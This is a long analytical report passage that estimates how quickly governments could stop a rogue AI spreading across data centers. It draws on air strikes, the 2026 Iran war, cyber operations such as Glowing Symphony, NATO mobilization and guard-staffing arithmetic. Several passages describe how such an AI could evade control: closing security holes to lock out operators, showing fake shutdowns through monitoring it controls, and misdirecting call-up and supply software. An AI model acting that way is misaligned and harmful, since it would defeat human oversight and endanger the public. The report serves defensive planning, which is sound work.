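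The strike was meant only to deter further chemical attacks, and the planners did not target the runways. A government trying to stop a rogue AI could not rely on such a warning, because nobody knows whether it would deter the AI.

### A thousand targets in a day

Software has since sped up the planning. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel opened a war against Iran and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, as O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. American staff used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven also proposed which unit should strike each target, from what direction and with what weapons. The Decoder's *The US military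 used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Much of the target identification was done before the war. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), Senator Tim Kaine describes preselected lists of targets that the Pentagon used in the opening strikes. The software could match weapons to such a list far faster than a human staff could, but it did not update the information on the list.

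The Washington Post (2026) reports that an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, about an hour into the bombing. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed there, most of them children. Iranian state media gave a total of 182.

### How the school got onto the target list

The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two US officials as saying that preliminary findings of the Pentagon's investigation confirmed that American forces had hit the school. The building was once part of the adjacent Revolutionary Guards navy base. The Iranians walled it off between 2013 and 2016, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The American target database still listed it as a military building ten years later.

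Several people and systems could have caught the mistake:

- An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note, but did so in a program with no link to the official target database. Commanders never received it. The Decoder, summarizing reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that analysts looked at the building several times without anyone updating the entry, and that the database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on typing by hand.
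- The Pentagon's software for developing targets displayed warnings that old intelligence needed checking again. Senior officials bypassed them for "expediency", three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- Reviewers would normally have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, military experts explain that a reviewer who spotted something odd could have requested a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did.
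- Formal vetting of the intelligence behind a target is optional under US doctrine. Nobody has established publicly whether Central Command, the headquarters running the war, asked for it.

Accounts still differ on how much the AI tools contributed. Semafor's sources blame people. So does Crootof (2026) in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, noting that American forces killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015. O'Connor cites media reports that list over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March 2026 whether Maven had identified the school as a target. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

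The evidence so far suggests that the error was in the data before any AI tool used it. The tools may still have made it more dangerous by leaving less time for someone to notice it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that if AI simply copies what the military already does, "it can speed up that type of error." The same kind of software could also have helped catch the error, for instance by comparing every target with a public map or by finding the school's website.

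A thorough check would not have needed many people. At one hour per target, 42 analysts working 12-hour shifts could check 1,000 targets in two days. The US had chosen the date of the attack, so it could have taken the two days. Planners would feel much more pressure to skip the check if they were facing a rogue AI that was spreading.

Information about data center targets would also go out of date faster than information about naval bases. The Iranians' new wall was visible from above, but a company can rent a server hall to a new customer without any change visible to a satellite. A target folder compiled in January might still describe the building correctly in June but be wrong about whose computers are inside. Even if a strike option had been prepared years ahead, planners would have to check who the tenants were on the day of the strike.

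The Pentagon was also slow to learn from the mistake. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of damage assessment, which pointed to an American strike. But by early July, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), leaders had still not ordered the third stage, a full review of the intelligence, which the DIA usually conducts. A US official told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace it. Sources said that Central Command shared the investigators' interviews with only a few officers, although the interviews might have helped the commanders still bombing Iran avoid another such error.

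### Cruise missiles, bombers and hypersonic missiles

A Tomahawk flies at about 880 kilometers an hour and has a range of at least 1,600 kilometers, so its longest flights take nearly two hours. Ships and submarines carry it, and their crews can load a prepared route within minutes. Planning a new route takes longer, because the missile flies low and has to avoid hills and air defenses.

Bombers are about as fast, but with tankers they can fly almost any distance. A B-2 would need nearly six hours to fly the 5,200 kilometers to Fordo from Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean. That is about a third of the time it would need from Missouri. The Air Force sent six B-2s to the island in spring 2025, but they had left before the June strike.

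Truck-launched ballistic missiles are the quickest conventional weapons at short range. The US Army's Precision Strike Missile can hit a building up to about 500 kilometers away in less than ten minutes.

Hypersonic missiles are meant to combine this speed with a longer reach. They fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can steer on the way. The Army's version, Dark Eagle, has a published range of 2,775 kilometers, which it would cover in about half an hour at five times the speed of sound. The Army missed its goal of fielding a complete first battery by September 2025 and then aimed for early 2026. A battery has four launchers with two missiles each, and the Army planned a second one for later in 2026, so even on schedule it would have at most 16 missiles on launchers at the end of that year. The Navy plans to put the same missile on the destroyer *Zumwalt*, with the first test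 launch from the ship no earlier than 2027. Russia and China fielded hypersonic missiles before the United States. Russia has fired its air-launched Kinzhal at Ukraine since 2022, and China has had the DF-17, with a range of roughly 2,000 kilometers, since about 2020.

The United States has no conventional missile that can hit any point on Earth within an hour. In the 2000s the Pentagon wanted to put conventional warheads on some of its submarine-launched Trident missiles. Congress refused to fund the plan, largely because Russian officers who saw a launch could not have known whether the missile was nuclear.

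Faster missiles save little time when the other steps take days. At Shayrat, a missile that flew for ten minutes instead of an hour would have cut the total from 69 hours to a little over 68. At the invented rate used earlier, one doubling every 4 hours, a rogue AI could double 17 times in 69 hours, and the faster missile would prevent about a fifth of one doubling. A faster missile helps much more if the government has already decided to strike, or if the target is about to move.

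### Permission to strike in another country

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Presidents of both parties have concluded that they may order limited strikes without Congress's approval. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, applied a two-part test in a 2018 opinion on another strike against Syria. The president must reasonably believe that the strike serves important national interests, and its expected nature, scope and duration must fall short of a war in the constitutional sense. Government lawyers would probably conclude that a raid on one data center passes this test. A campaign against data centers in a dozen countries would be much harder to describe as less than war.

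The War Powers Resolution, passed in 1973 over President Nixon's veto, requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. The president must then report within 48 hours and withdraw the forces after 60 days unless Congress approves, with up to 30 more days if needed for a safe withdrawal. In practice these rules hardly slow a first strike. In June 2025 the administration notified congressional leaders after the bombers had left Iranian airspace, and Trump sent the written report on 23 June. Four days later the Senate voted down a resolution against further hostilities by 53 to 47. Presidents have also interpreted the 60-day limit loosely. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air operations in Libya could continue beyond it because they did not amount to "hostilities".

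Once the president decides, the order goes through the secretary of defense to the regional commander. Before that, military lawyers check whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify a target. Human Rights Watch thinks the Americans failed to do this at Minab (*Iran*, 2026).

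Planners estimate civilian harm in steps. They look for civilian buildings within reach of the blast, consider a smaller bomb, a different fuse or a different angle, and, if civilians would still be in danger, estimate casualties from how many people are usually in the area at that time of day. If the number is too high for the commander to approve, the request goes to a higher commander. All this depends on labeling each building correctly. An analyst who believed that the school in Minab was part of a naval base would not have counted any children there. Michigan Public reports that the Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent.

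International law could also delay a strike, because it normally lets a state use force on another's territory only with that state's consent, with UN Security Council approval or in self-defense. If the host government consents, its own police can go to the building. Without consent or Council approval, lawyers would have to decide whether an AI's actions count as an armed attack and whether the host is unwilling or unable to stop them. No government has had to make that argument about software, so the review could easily take longer than the 64 hours that passed before the Shayrat strike was approved.

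### One hour, six hours and a day

The table gives rough time limits for hitting a building that planners have already studied. Times are measured from the president's order and assume that the weapons are loaded and ready. The one-hour limits include 20 minutes to pass on the order and prepare, and the six-hour limit for bombers includes an hour for this.

| Deadline | Weapon | Where it has to be |
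|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Armed aircraft already in the air | Within about 600 km |
| 1 hour | Precision Strike Missile | Within about 500 km, on land |
| 1 hour | Tomahawk | Ship or submarine within about 600 km |
| 1 hour | Dark Eagle, if operational | Within about 2,800 km, on land |
| 6 hours | Tomahawk | Ship or submarine within 1,600 km |
| 6 hours | Bomber at an overseas base | Within about 4,500 km |
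| 24 hours | Bomber in the United States | Nearly anywhere, if tankers are in place |

A destroyer in the Persian Gulf could hit most data centers in the Gulf states within an hour. A building in northwestern China, up to 2,500 kilometers from the sea, is beyond the Tomahawk's basic range, and a bomber would have to cross a long stretch of well-defended airspace to reach it. China also has nuclear weapons, so an American president would probably take longer to decide on that strike than on any other in the table.

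Bombers based in the United States have little time to spare within the 24-hour limit. The flight to Fordo took 18 and a half hours, which leaves five and a half for everything else. If loading conventional bombs took roughly as long as loading nuclear ones, a crew that started with an empty aircraft would miss the deadline even with a perfect target folder. Without a folder, planners would first have to work out where to aim.

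## Military cyber operations and Operation Glowing Symphony

A command sent over the internet crosses an ocean in a fraction of a second, while the cruise missiles fired at Shayrat took about an hour. Such a command can also shut down one company's servers while other companies' servers in the same building keep running. But operators first need access to the target's computers, which can take months to gain.

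The best-documented American case is Operation Glowing Symphony. In November 2016 U.S. Cyber Command, which directs US military operations on computer networks, attacked the media network of the Islamic State (ISIS), the jihadist group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria. ISIS used the network to publish videos and magazines that recruited followers and encouraged attacks abroad. According to an NPR interview carried by WRVO (2019), this was probably the largest and longest offensive cyber operation the US military had launched.

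### Seven months from the first briefing to the order

Martelle (2018), in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, arranges the declassified orders by date. The military had ordered cyber support for the war against ISIS in March 2015, but a Cyber Command briefing from April 2016 still described what that support should be only in very general terms. On 5 May 2016 an order set up Joint Task Force ARES to develop tools for damaging ISIS networks, computers and phones, but did not yet allow it to attack anything.

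According to NPR's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* (2019), a commander known publicly only as Neil realized that the whole ISIS media operation depended on about ten accounts and servers, and called it "a house of cards". The task force spent the spring and summer getting into the network and mapping it. It used ordinary hacking methods rather than rare secret tools, so it spent most of that time learning who ran which account and what depended on it.

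On 12 September, staff finished a concept of operations, the plan that superiors review. It set out the objectives and how to measure success. The plan also treated cyber attacks as a kind of "fires", the military term for artillery and air strikes, and coordinated them in much the same way. Martelle concludes that cyber operations may be changing military planning less than people assume. Authorization came on 8 November, 57 days after the plan and 210 days after the April briefing.

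### The argument over other countries' servers

Some of the ISIS material was on commercial servers in countries outside the war zone, including US allies. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that officials had argued over whether to warn those governments first. The CIA, the State Department and the FBI wanted to warn them, because an ally that discovered an American attack on its territory might stop sharing intelligence or helping with police investigations. Pentagon officials saw no need to warn them and worried that the plan would leak.

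The National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy, delayed the operation, according to The Defense Post's *US cyber war against ISIS faced bureaucratic hurdles, newly declassified documents reveal*. Officials agreed on a notification plan on 4 November, four days before the authorization. The government blacked out nearly all of the plan, but the released pages list contacts for Israel and the Netherlands.

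ISIS had few defenders in any government, and the United States was already bombing it. A rogue AI on rented servers would raise the same question in each country where it ran, and some of those governments might doubt that the AI was dangerous.

### The first hour

Neil told Temple-Raston (2019), the NPR reporter who investigated the operation, that more than 80 people crowded into the operations room at Fort Meade, Maryland. The operators had rehearsed and were waiting for the word "Fire". When it came, they logged in to the accounts, locked the owners out and deleted files, while others crossed targets off a list on the wall. They had to work quickly, because an ISIS administrator who saw one account fail could have protected the rest.

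A security question stopped an operator at one account. An analyst who had been following the account's owner for about a year stood up and called out the answer. Without that year of study, the step could have taken far longer or failed.

General Paul Nakasone, who led the task force, later said he knew within the first 60 minutes that the operation was succeeding. It continued for months because ISIS tried to rebuild, and Cyber Command extended it in July 2017.

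| Step | Operation Glowing Symphony |
|---|---|
| Detection | None needed, since ISIS published its propaganda openly |
| Identification | Months of mapping the network |
| Decision | 57 days from the written plan to the authorization |
| Preparation | About six months from the founding of the task force, overlapping with the two steps above |
| Travel | Seconds at most |
| Effect | First results within an hour, then months of work to stop ISIS rebuilding |

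### How much it achieved

Cyber Command reviewed the operation after 30 and 120 days. It concluded that it had "successfully contested ISIS in the information domain" and forced the group to spend time and resources, according to an AFP report on SecurityWeek. Participants told NPR that most of the targeted servers were still down six months after the launch.

The outside evidence is thinner. Martelle points to a study by Audrey Alexander, a researcher at George Washington University, of English-language ISIS supporters on Twitter. Their activity rose and fell in cycles, on a downward trend, until November 2016, when it dropped sharply and did not recover. The timing fits the operation, but Twitter was deleting extremist accounts during the same period, and ISIS was losing territory and people in the battle for Mosul, which had begun in October. The study cannot separate the operation's effect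 from these other causes.

Cyber Command planned to copy data from the servers and use it to find more targets, but it could not handle the terabytes it collected, according to a news report kept by the National Security Archive. If an AI were copying itself, such data could show where the copies went, so a backlog of unread data would delay finding them.

### Who may approve a cyber operation

Operation Glowing Symphony ran under Presidential Policy Directive 20, which President Obama signed in October 2012. The directive was secret until Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked it in 2013. It required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States. Other departments could raise objections through the National Security Council. The government also needed the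 consent of any country where effects would occur, with exceptions such as military action the president had approved. Under these rules, a dispute over a few rented servers in Europe could reach the White House.

The directive gave the defense secretary limited advance authority to order defensive cyber operations, including some outside US government networks, if an attack was imminent or under way and there was no time to reach the president. It also warned that an offensive operation might take considerable time to prepare if the government did not already have access to the target.

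President Trump replaced the directive in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. Its text is classified, but the Pentagon's top lawyer said in 2020 that it lets the president delegate well-defined authority to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations. The secretary can then approve operations within those limits without going back to the White House for each one.

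In the same month, Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019, which defines secret military cyber operations as a "traditional military activity". This exempts them from the rules for covert action, including the requirement for a written presidential finding. The exemption also covers preparatory work, so the military can look for access before a crisis. A separate provision allows Cyber Command, once the country's leaders authorize it, to act abroad against sustained cyber campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Forrester's *White House Announces The 2026 Cyber Strategy For America* counts the act among the changes that allowed more aggressive operations on foreign networks. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s Cyber Strategy* argued at the time that the shorter approval process made it more important for the Pentagon to show restraint.

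Shortages of people and tools now limit operations more than the need for permission does. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, said in September 2026 that "the demand far exceeds the supply" (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). Cyber Command told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the military struggles to recruit suitable people and to keep experienced operators, who can earn more in private companies. CFR's *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran* casts doubt on whether the command can support a war and run more independent campaigns at once. A request to act against a rogue AI during a war would compete for the same operators.

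A rogue AI also fits none of the existing categories well. It is not one of the four countries in the 2019 act, though an AI working for one of them might be covered. The president could approve an operation directly, but lawyers would have to write new limits for the commanders while the AI was active. The FBI would handle most of the response on American soil. It has used court warrants to remove hackers' software from hundreds of privately owned computers at a time.

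### What the 2026 strategies say

In a cyber strategy published in March 2026, the White House promised to use offensive as well as defensive operations and to encourage companies to disrupt hostile networks. According to The Strategist's *Washington's 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations*, the strategy makes attacks a routine tool of statecraft instead of a last resort, but continues policy in place since 2018. Tan (2026), in *Going on the Offensive*, reports that a presidential memorandum in August set up a program for vetted companies to run operations, under government control, against foreign criminal groups. Tan's paper was written for the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group that opposes the idea. The companies could relieve the shortage of operators, but the program covers criminal organizations and would have to be rewritten to cover an AI that doesn't belong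 to one.

The Pentagon's strategy, its first since 2023, is supposed to turn these aims into military priorities. Officials first promised it for the summer. In September, shortly before a planned release, Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* reported that, on offense, the strategy was expected to have planners prepare cyber operations alongside air strikes as a normal part of a campaign and to offer regional commanders more cyber options. Sutton had promised in June that it would set a "clear and specific vision" for using AI across the cyber force, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD cyber strategy will set a ‘clear and specific vision’ for AI* (2026). These previews cover AI as a tool for the military's own operators and do not mention AI as an opponent.

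### The blackout in Caracas

On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Parts of the city lost power during the raid, and President Trump attributed the blackout to American technical skill.

Officials have publicly confirmed that cyber forces took part. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told reporters that Cyber Command had helped to clear a path for the aircraft, and BISI's *Trump's Cyber Strategy* notes that the March strategy credits cyber forces with a role in capturing Maduro. It is less certain that they caused the blackout. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that a cyberattack had cut the power. It also reported that most residents got power back within minutes, while some neighborhoods near the raided base waited up to 36 hours. But experts told CyberScoop, the news site Otto edits, that the visible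 physical attacks alone could explain the outages. Bomb damage would explain the long outages near the base at least as well as hacking would.

If the officials are right, the raid shows that a cyberattack can cut a city's power at a planned minute and let it come back soon afterward. But the Americans chose the date and had been building up forces near Venezuela for months, so it is still unclear how quickly the United States could do this to a grid it had not studied.

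The timing of an earlier attack is better documented. In December 2015 hackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian military intelligence officers, cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had been inside the power companies' networks for at least six months. Ukrainian crews restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand. A blackout of that length would have done very little to a data center with generators and a day's fuel.

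### Whether prepared access would survive an AI

Governments keep access to each other's infrastructure for later use. In 2024 US agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The United States presumably has comparable access abroad, but the list of systems it can reach is secret. The list probably covers what past planners considered important, such as command networks, air defenses, telephone systems and power grids, and it may include some large state-run data centers in rival countries. Rented servers and office computers that an AI took over last week would be on the list only by chance.

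Officials may also hesitate to use the access they have. If an operation shuts down a foreign data center, the owner learns that somebody was inside and will look for other intruders. An intelligence agency that has been reading a rival's messages through the same access would lose its source, so it has a reason to object.

Operators also lose access over time, as administrators change passwords or update software. In a hypothetical example, if routine changes have a 5 percent chance of closing a given access each week, the chance that it still works after 26 weeks is 0.95^26, or about 26 percent. A second, independent access with the same odds raises the chance that at least one works to about 46 percent.

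An AI that had just seized a data center would have good reason to make such changes immediately, because the owner's staff would be trying to get back in. If it made as many changes in an hour as the staff used to make in a week, the chance that a single access still worked would fall to 26 percent in 26 hours. After 64 hours, roughly the time it took to identify the attacker and approve the Shayrat strike, the chance would be about 4 percent. ISIS could not rebuild nearly that fast, because its administrators were people who had to rent new servers during a war.

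The calculation assumes that the AI is good at closing security holes, including ones it does not know about. It might miss some, especially in equipment it does not control, such as the network provider's routers outside the building or the chips that manage a server's power supply. Access to that equipment would therefore be more valuable, and governments would have to obtain it before the crisis.

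### Whether AI tools shorten the preparation

In July 2026, AI agents went from one compromised machine at Hugging Face to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. This suggests that much of the mapping that took Task Force ARES months might now take days against a poorly defended network. The agents, however, acted without legal review and without regard for whose computers they damaged.

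The Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, are giving their staff wider access to commercial AI models that find software flaws and automate parts of operations. Defense One quotes the NSA's deputy director as wanting "all the models". The published details come mostly from defensive work. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an Army task force has mapped out an entire protection team of AI agents, with roles such as network analyst. The Army's *Speed as a Weapon*, published by DVIDS, describes AI helping commanders assess an intrusion faster. Neither account gives the time needed to prepare an attack before and after AI was introduced.

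The advantage from any gain may not last, because defenders use the same tools to find and fix the flaws first. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* predicts that the winner of the race for AI-enabled offense will get a significant but perhaps temporary advantage. A rogue AI would also have such tools to defend itself. Approvals would not get much faster either. Software could draft a notification plan for thirty governments in minutes, but their officials would still have to read it and decide.

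### Whether to try cyber means first

Sutton describes cyber operations as options that leaders can use "below the level of armed conflict" before they turn to physical force. They are attractive against a data center abroad because they can target the AI's accounts without affecting a hospital's servers in the next rack, and their effects may be reversible if the identification was wrong. Operators inside a network can also see what is running there, which a satellite cannot, so cyber access is useful for identification even when the government ends up sending police or a missile. In Iraq, American forces jammed the communications of an ISIS headquarters to make its leaders move to backup posts, which revealed where those posts were.

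The objection to a cyber operation is that nobody can promise a commander it will work. A software update the night before or a changed password can make it fail, though neither would affect a missile's speed or blast. The operation may also only appear to succeed. An AI that controlled a data center's monitoring could show the intruders a shutdown that never happened, so somebody would have to check the building's power draw or network traffic from outside.

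Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different starting points. If the operators already have access and permission, a cyber operation could take effect within minutes of the order, sooner than any aircraft or missile could arrive. If they still need to gain access, no one can predict how long the operation would take, and a government that waited for it to succeed could lose the hours in which soldiers or a strike might still have helped. It would be safer to start the cyber attempt and the physical preparations at the same time, and to set a time at which the government stops waiting for the operators. If the owner is willing to help, neither is needed at first, because the owner's staff or the cloud company already have the kind of access that Task Force ARES spent months acquiring.

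## Mobilizing large forces over days, weeks and months

A cyber operation or an air strike can stop a data center, but somebody has to guard the site afterward so that nobody restarts it. If there are hundreds of such sites, or if the power fails across half a country, guarding them takes more people than any government keeps on alert. NATO's published targets for assembling a large force allow up to six months for the last units.

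### NATO's three tiers

The Polish research institute OSW (2022) gives the size of each tier of the NATO Force Model, the alliance's pool of national troops, as planned that year:

| Tier | Readiness time | Troops | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 10 days | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 10 to 30 days | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 | 30 to 180 days | 500,000 | 800,000 |

Euronews (2022) summarized the plan as sending forces already in Europe first, then operational reserves, and finally American and Canadian troops from across the Atlantic. Egmont Institute's *The New Force Model* gives the size of the third tier as "at least" 500,000 troops.

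NATO (2025) lists the tiers and their readiness times but no longer gives troop numbers, and claims only to have "more than tripled" the high-readiness forces potentially available. The old NATO Response Force had 40,000 troops, so tripling it would give 120,000. The 300,000 planned for the first two tiers would be more than seven times its size. NATO may be counting from a different starting point, but the published figures don't show whether it has reached the 2022 target.

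The quickest part of the model is the Allied Reaction Force, which has 40,000 soldiers, sailors and aircrew. Italy, Spain, France, Britain and Turkey are the main contributors, according to the Bundeswehr's *NATO's Allied Reaction Force*. The Atlantic Council's *A NATO Rapid Reaction Force* (2024) argues that troops who must start operating within ten days have to come by air, so they can't be an armored force arriving by road and rail. Another Atlantic Council paper estimates that Russia could overrun the Baltic states within a week, before the reaction forces of the time could intervene.

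### The American share

NATO has relied on the United States for a large part of the second and third tiers. In May 2026 the Trump administration told its allies it would make fewer forces available. The cuts covered an aircraft carrier, refueling planes and dozens of fighters, according to ABC News' *NATO commander* (2026). In *US tells Europe, Canada to boost NATO air and naval forces*, Siebold (2026) reported that General Alexus Grynkewich, the American who commands NATO forces in Europe, called the earlier arrangement an "unhealthy co-dependence". A month later, Grynkewich said the Europeans had largely filled the gaps.

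They did so mostly by assigning units they already had. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian research center ICDS, reports that they replaced almost 90 percent of the withdrawn air defenses this way. This gives the commander a fuller list of available units but adds no soldiers to Europe's armies. The brief cites one estimate that replacing the American contribution would take another 300,000 troops, organized in 50 brigades.

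Having enough units does not solve the problem of moving and directing them. Stewart (2026), in *A European Way of War Without the United States*, finds that European armies have plenty of tanks, artillery and aircraft but depend on the United States for heavy transport, communications and experienced planning staff. Stewart examines the worst case, in which all American help is missing on the first day.

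### Permits at the border

Troops moving across Europe also need permission from each country they cross. European Union auditors found that one member state requires 45 days' notice except in an emergency, and that another refused passage to tanks because they exceeded its road weight limits (Euronews, 2025). A unit ready to move in ten days could therefore wait another 35 days for permission. The emergency exception would help during an invasion, which is easy to recognize, but it might help less if officials first had to agree that a software problem was an emergency.

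The EU is rewriting its rules on military movements, with plans for an emergency system for large movements and a pool of shared transport, according to the Council of the EU. Parliament's committees backed the reform by 49 votes to nine, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs in favour of facilitating military mobility* (2026). Negotiators have reportedly settled on at most five days for a peacetime permit and 6 to 12 hours in an emergency. These figures need confirmation because they come from ИноСМИ's *"Заигрались в танки". Поляки советуют властям ЕС научиться быстро бегать* (2026), a Russian state outlet's translation of a Polish news report. Parliament wants the system ready by 2028, Eunews reports.

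Twelve hours would be a great improvement for an army, but the rogue AI in the earlier hypothetical example grew eightfold in that time.

### Four deployments

The US Army's 82nd Airborne Division in North Carolina keeps a brigade of roughly 4,000 soldiers ready to deploy, with the first able to leave within 18 hours of notice. On 31 December 2019, a crowd attacked the entrance to the US embassy in Baghdad, and a battalion of about 750 paratroopers began leaving for Kuwait the same day. About 100 marines reached the embassy first because they were already in Kuwait. The crowd withdrew on 1 January, at about the time the first paratroopers were landing.

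Larger forces took much longer. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and American forces began leaving for Saudi Arabia on 7 August. Fighters and the first paratroopers arrived within about two days, but they had few weapons that could stop tanks. The first ship with a heavy division's equipment docked on 27 August. About half a million American troops were in the region when the air war began on 17 January 1991.

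Russia announced a call-up of 300,000 men on 21 September 2022. When the defense minister declared the call-up complete 37 days later, 82,000 were in the war zone and 218,000 were still training. After Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, Israel called up 300,000 reservists in 48 hours and about 360,000 within days.

| Step | Saudi Arabia, 1990 | Russia, 2022 | Israel, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and identification | Hours | None needed, since the war was seven months old | Minutes to notice the attack, hours to grasp its size |
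| Decision | Five days | About two weeks after Ukraine's breakthrough near Kharkiv | Same day |
| Preparation | Hours for the first units, weeks for reservists | 37 days for the call-up, longer for training | Two days to call up 300,000 |
| Travel | About two days for the first troops, 163 days to build up the full force | Days to weeks | Mostly hours, by car and bus |
| Effect | Ground attack 201 days after the first departures | Front steadied over the winter, partly for other reasons | Ground invasion of Gaza after 20 days |

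The Israeli figure is the fastest of the three for a large force, but it measures how quickly reservists were called up, and they were of little use on the first morning. At Nir Oz, a village near Gaza, the first soldiers arrived after the attackers had left.

### Where the days go

Mobilization depends as much on people's willingness to serve as on how fast the government can reach them. Israel phoned and texted reservists who already had units and knew where to report, and many set out before anyone called. Russian officials carried paper summonses to homes and workplaces, and sent some to men who were too old or too ill to serve. Meanwhile, more than 200,000 Russians crossed into Kazakhstan in two weeks. Reservists might come quickly to defend their own towns from a rogue AI, or they might stay with their families if the phones and the power had failed.

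Equipment causes the next delay. Israel's depots did not have enough modern helmets and body armor for everyone, so relatives and donors bought some. An army can shorten this delay by storing complete sets of vehicles where it expects to fight and flying in only the crews. This works when planners know the location in advance, as they might for the largest data centers.

Training took most of the time in Russia's mobilization, but some men went to the front with hardly any preparation, and a few were dead within three weeks of the announcement. Guarding a gate takes much less training than attacking a trench, but someone who has never served still needs weeks to learn to handle a rifle safely.

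Waiting for ammunition can delay a force that is otherwise ready. During the Los Angeles riots of 1992, about 2,000 members of the California National Guard reported to their armories within six hours of the governor's order. The first troops did not go onto the streets until about 17 hours after the order, largely because their ammunition had to come by helicopter from a base far to the north.

Transport takes longest when the equipment is heavy. A C-17 transport plane carries one tank at a time, so flying in an American armored brigade's tanks alone would take 87 flights. Ships carry far more but are slow and can break down. In August 1990 the *Antares* lost power in the Atlantic while carrying part of the equipment of the first heavy division sent to Saudi Arabia. A tug brought the ship to Spain, and the cargo arrived weeks late.

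Occupying data centers at home would avoid much of this, because soldiers could go by bus and would not need tanks. Washington after the attack on the Capitol is a better comparison than 1990. By 20 January 2021, two weeks after the attack, about 25,000 National Guard members from across the country were guarding the city.

### What so many people would do

The first task would be guarding power and water plants. The United States has about 55,000 electrical substations. Keeping four guards on duty at each one around the clock would take more than 900,000 soldiers, allowing for shifts, days off and support staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2014 that federal regulators had identified about 30 substations as critical. Guarding those would take about 500 soldiers.

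Guards can stop saboteurs or shoot at small drones, but they cannot stop an AI from opening a substation's switches through the network. The grid company then needs people who can drive to the site and operate the switches by hand, as Ukrainian crews did in 2015. Few soldiers know how to do this, but they could drive the engineers, carry fuel to generators and protect crews working at night.

Soldiers have often filled in for failed services. When Britain ran short of tanker drivers in 2021, the government put military drivers on standby on 27 September, and after some training they began delivering fuel on 4 October, in an operation involving about 200 military personnel. A week is quick for a fuel shortage, but a hospital with two days' fuel for its generators could not wait that long. Armies would also have to take such drivers from their own supply units, which would be busy.

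The last task is keeping order. If card payments, phones and traffic lights stopped working, police would have trouble with crowds at shops and fuel stations long before anyone ran out of food. Soldiers can hand out water, direct traffic and give people information. Their power to search or arrest civilians depends on who commands them and on the law.

### An estimate for 100 data centers

Suppose a government wants to hold 100 data centers around the clock after their staff have shut them down. Nobody is shooting at the soldiers, and each site needs 30 of them on duty:

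- 8 at two gates
- 4 on patrol along the fence
- 8 at the power and cooling equipment
- 4 at the network and control rooms
- 6 in reserve

Three eight-hour shifts bring the number to 90. If everyone gets one day off in seven, the site needs 90 × 7/6 = 105. Commanders, medics, cooks and drivers add another 20 percent, for a total of 126. In general, S sites with p soldiers on duty at each need

N = S × p × 3 × 7/6 × 1.2 = 4.2 × S × p.

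For 100 sites this gives 12,600 soldiers. The sites also need engineers who can tell whether the machines are really off. Keeping four on duty at a time, with the same shifts and days off, takes 14 engineers per site.

| Data centers | Soldiers | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12,600 | 1,400 |
| 1,000 | 126,000 | 14,000 |
| 4,000, roughly the number in the United States | 504,000 | 56,000 |

The 25,000 Guard members who reached Washington in two weeks could have held about 200 sites. Holding every American data center would take more than the roughly 450,000 soldiers in the active US Army.

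The total depends mainly on how many soldiers must be on duty at once. A small site with one door might need only 10 on duty, or 42 in all. A campus of a dozen buildings could need 100 on duty, or 420 in all. More would be needed if the AI's helpers or drones attacked the guards. Taking the building to begin with would require different troops.

A government would probably run out of engineers before it ran out of soldiers. An army can train a truck driver in an afternoon to guard a gate, but data center technicians need much longer training and already have jobs, many of them at the sites in question. The government could reduce the number of engineers and soldiers it needs by removing or disabling essential parts, such as network equipment, and then leaving a handful of guards. This would be sensible for sites that nobody needs back soon, but not for a site that also runs hospital records.

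### The software that moves an army

A call-up depends on personnel lists, phone networks, payrolls, fuel orders and rail timetables. A rogue AI could try to delay or misdirect soldiers instead of fighting them. It might send half a brigade a message canceling the call-up, or change the quantities in an ammunition order. Staff would then have to spend time checking every instruction, including the genuine ones.

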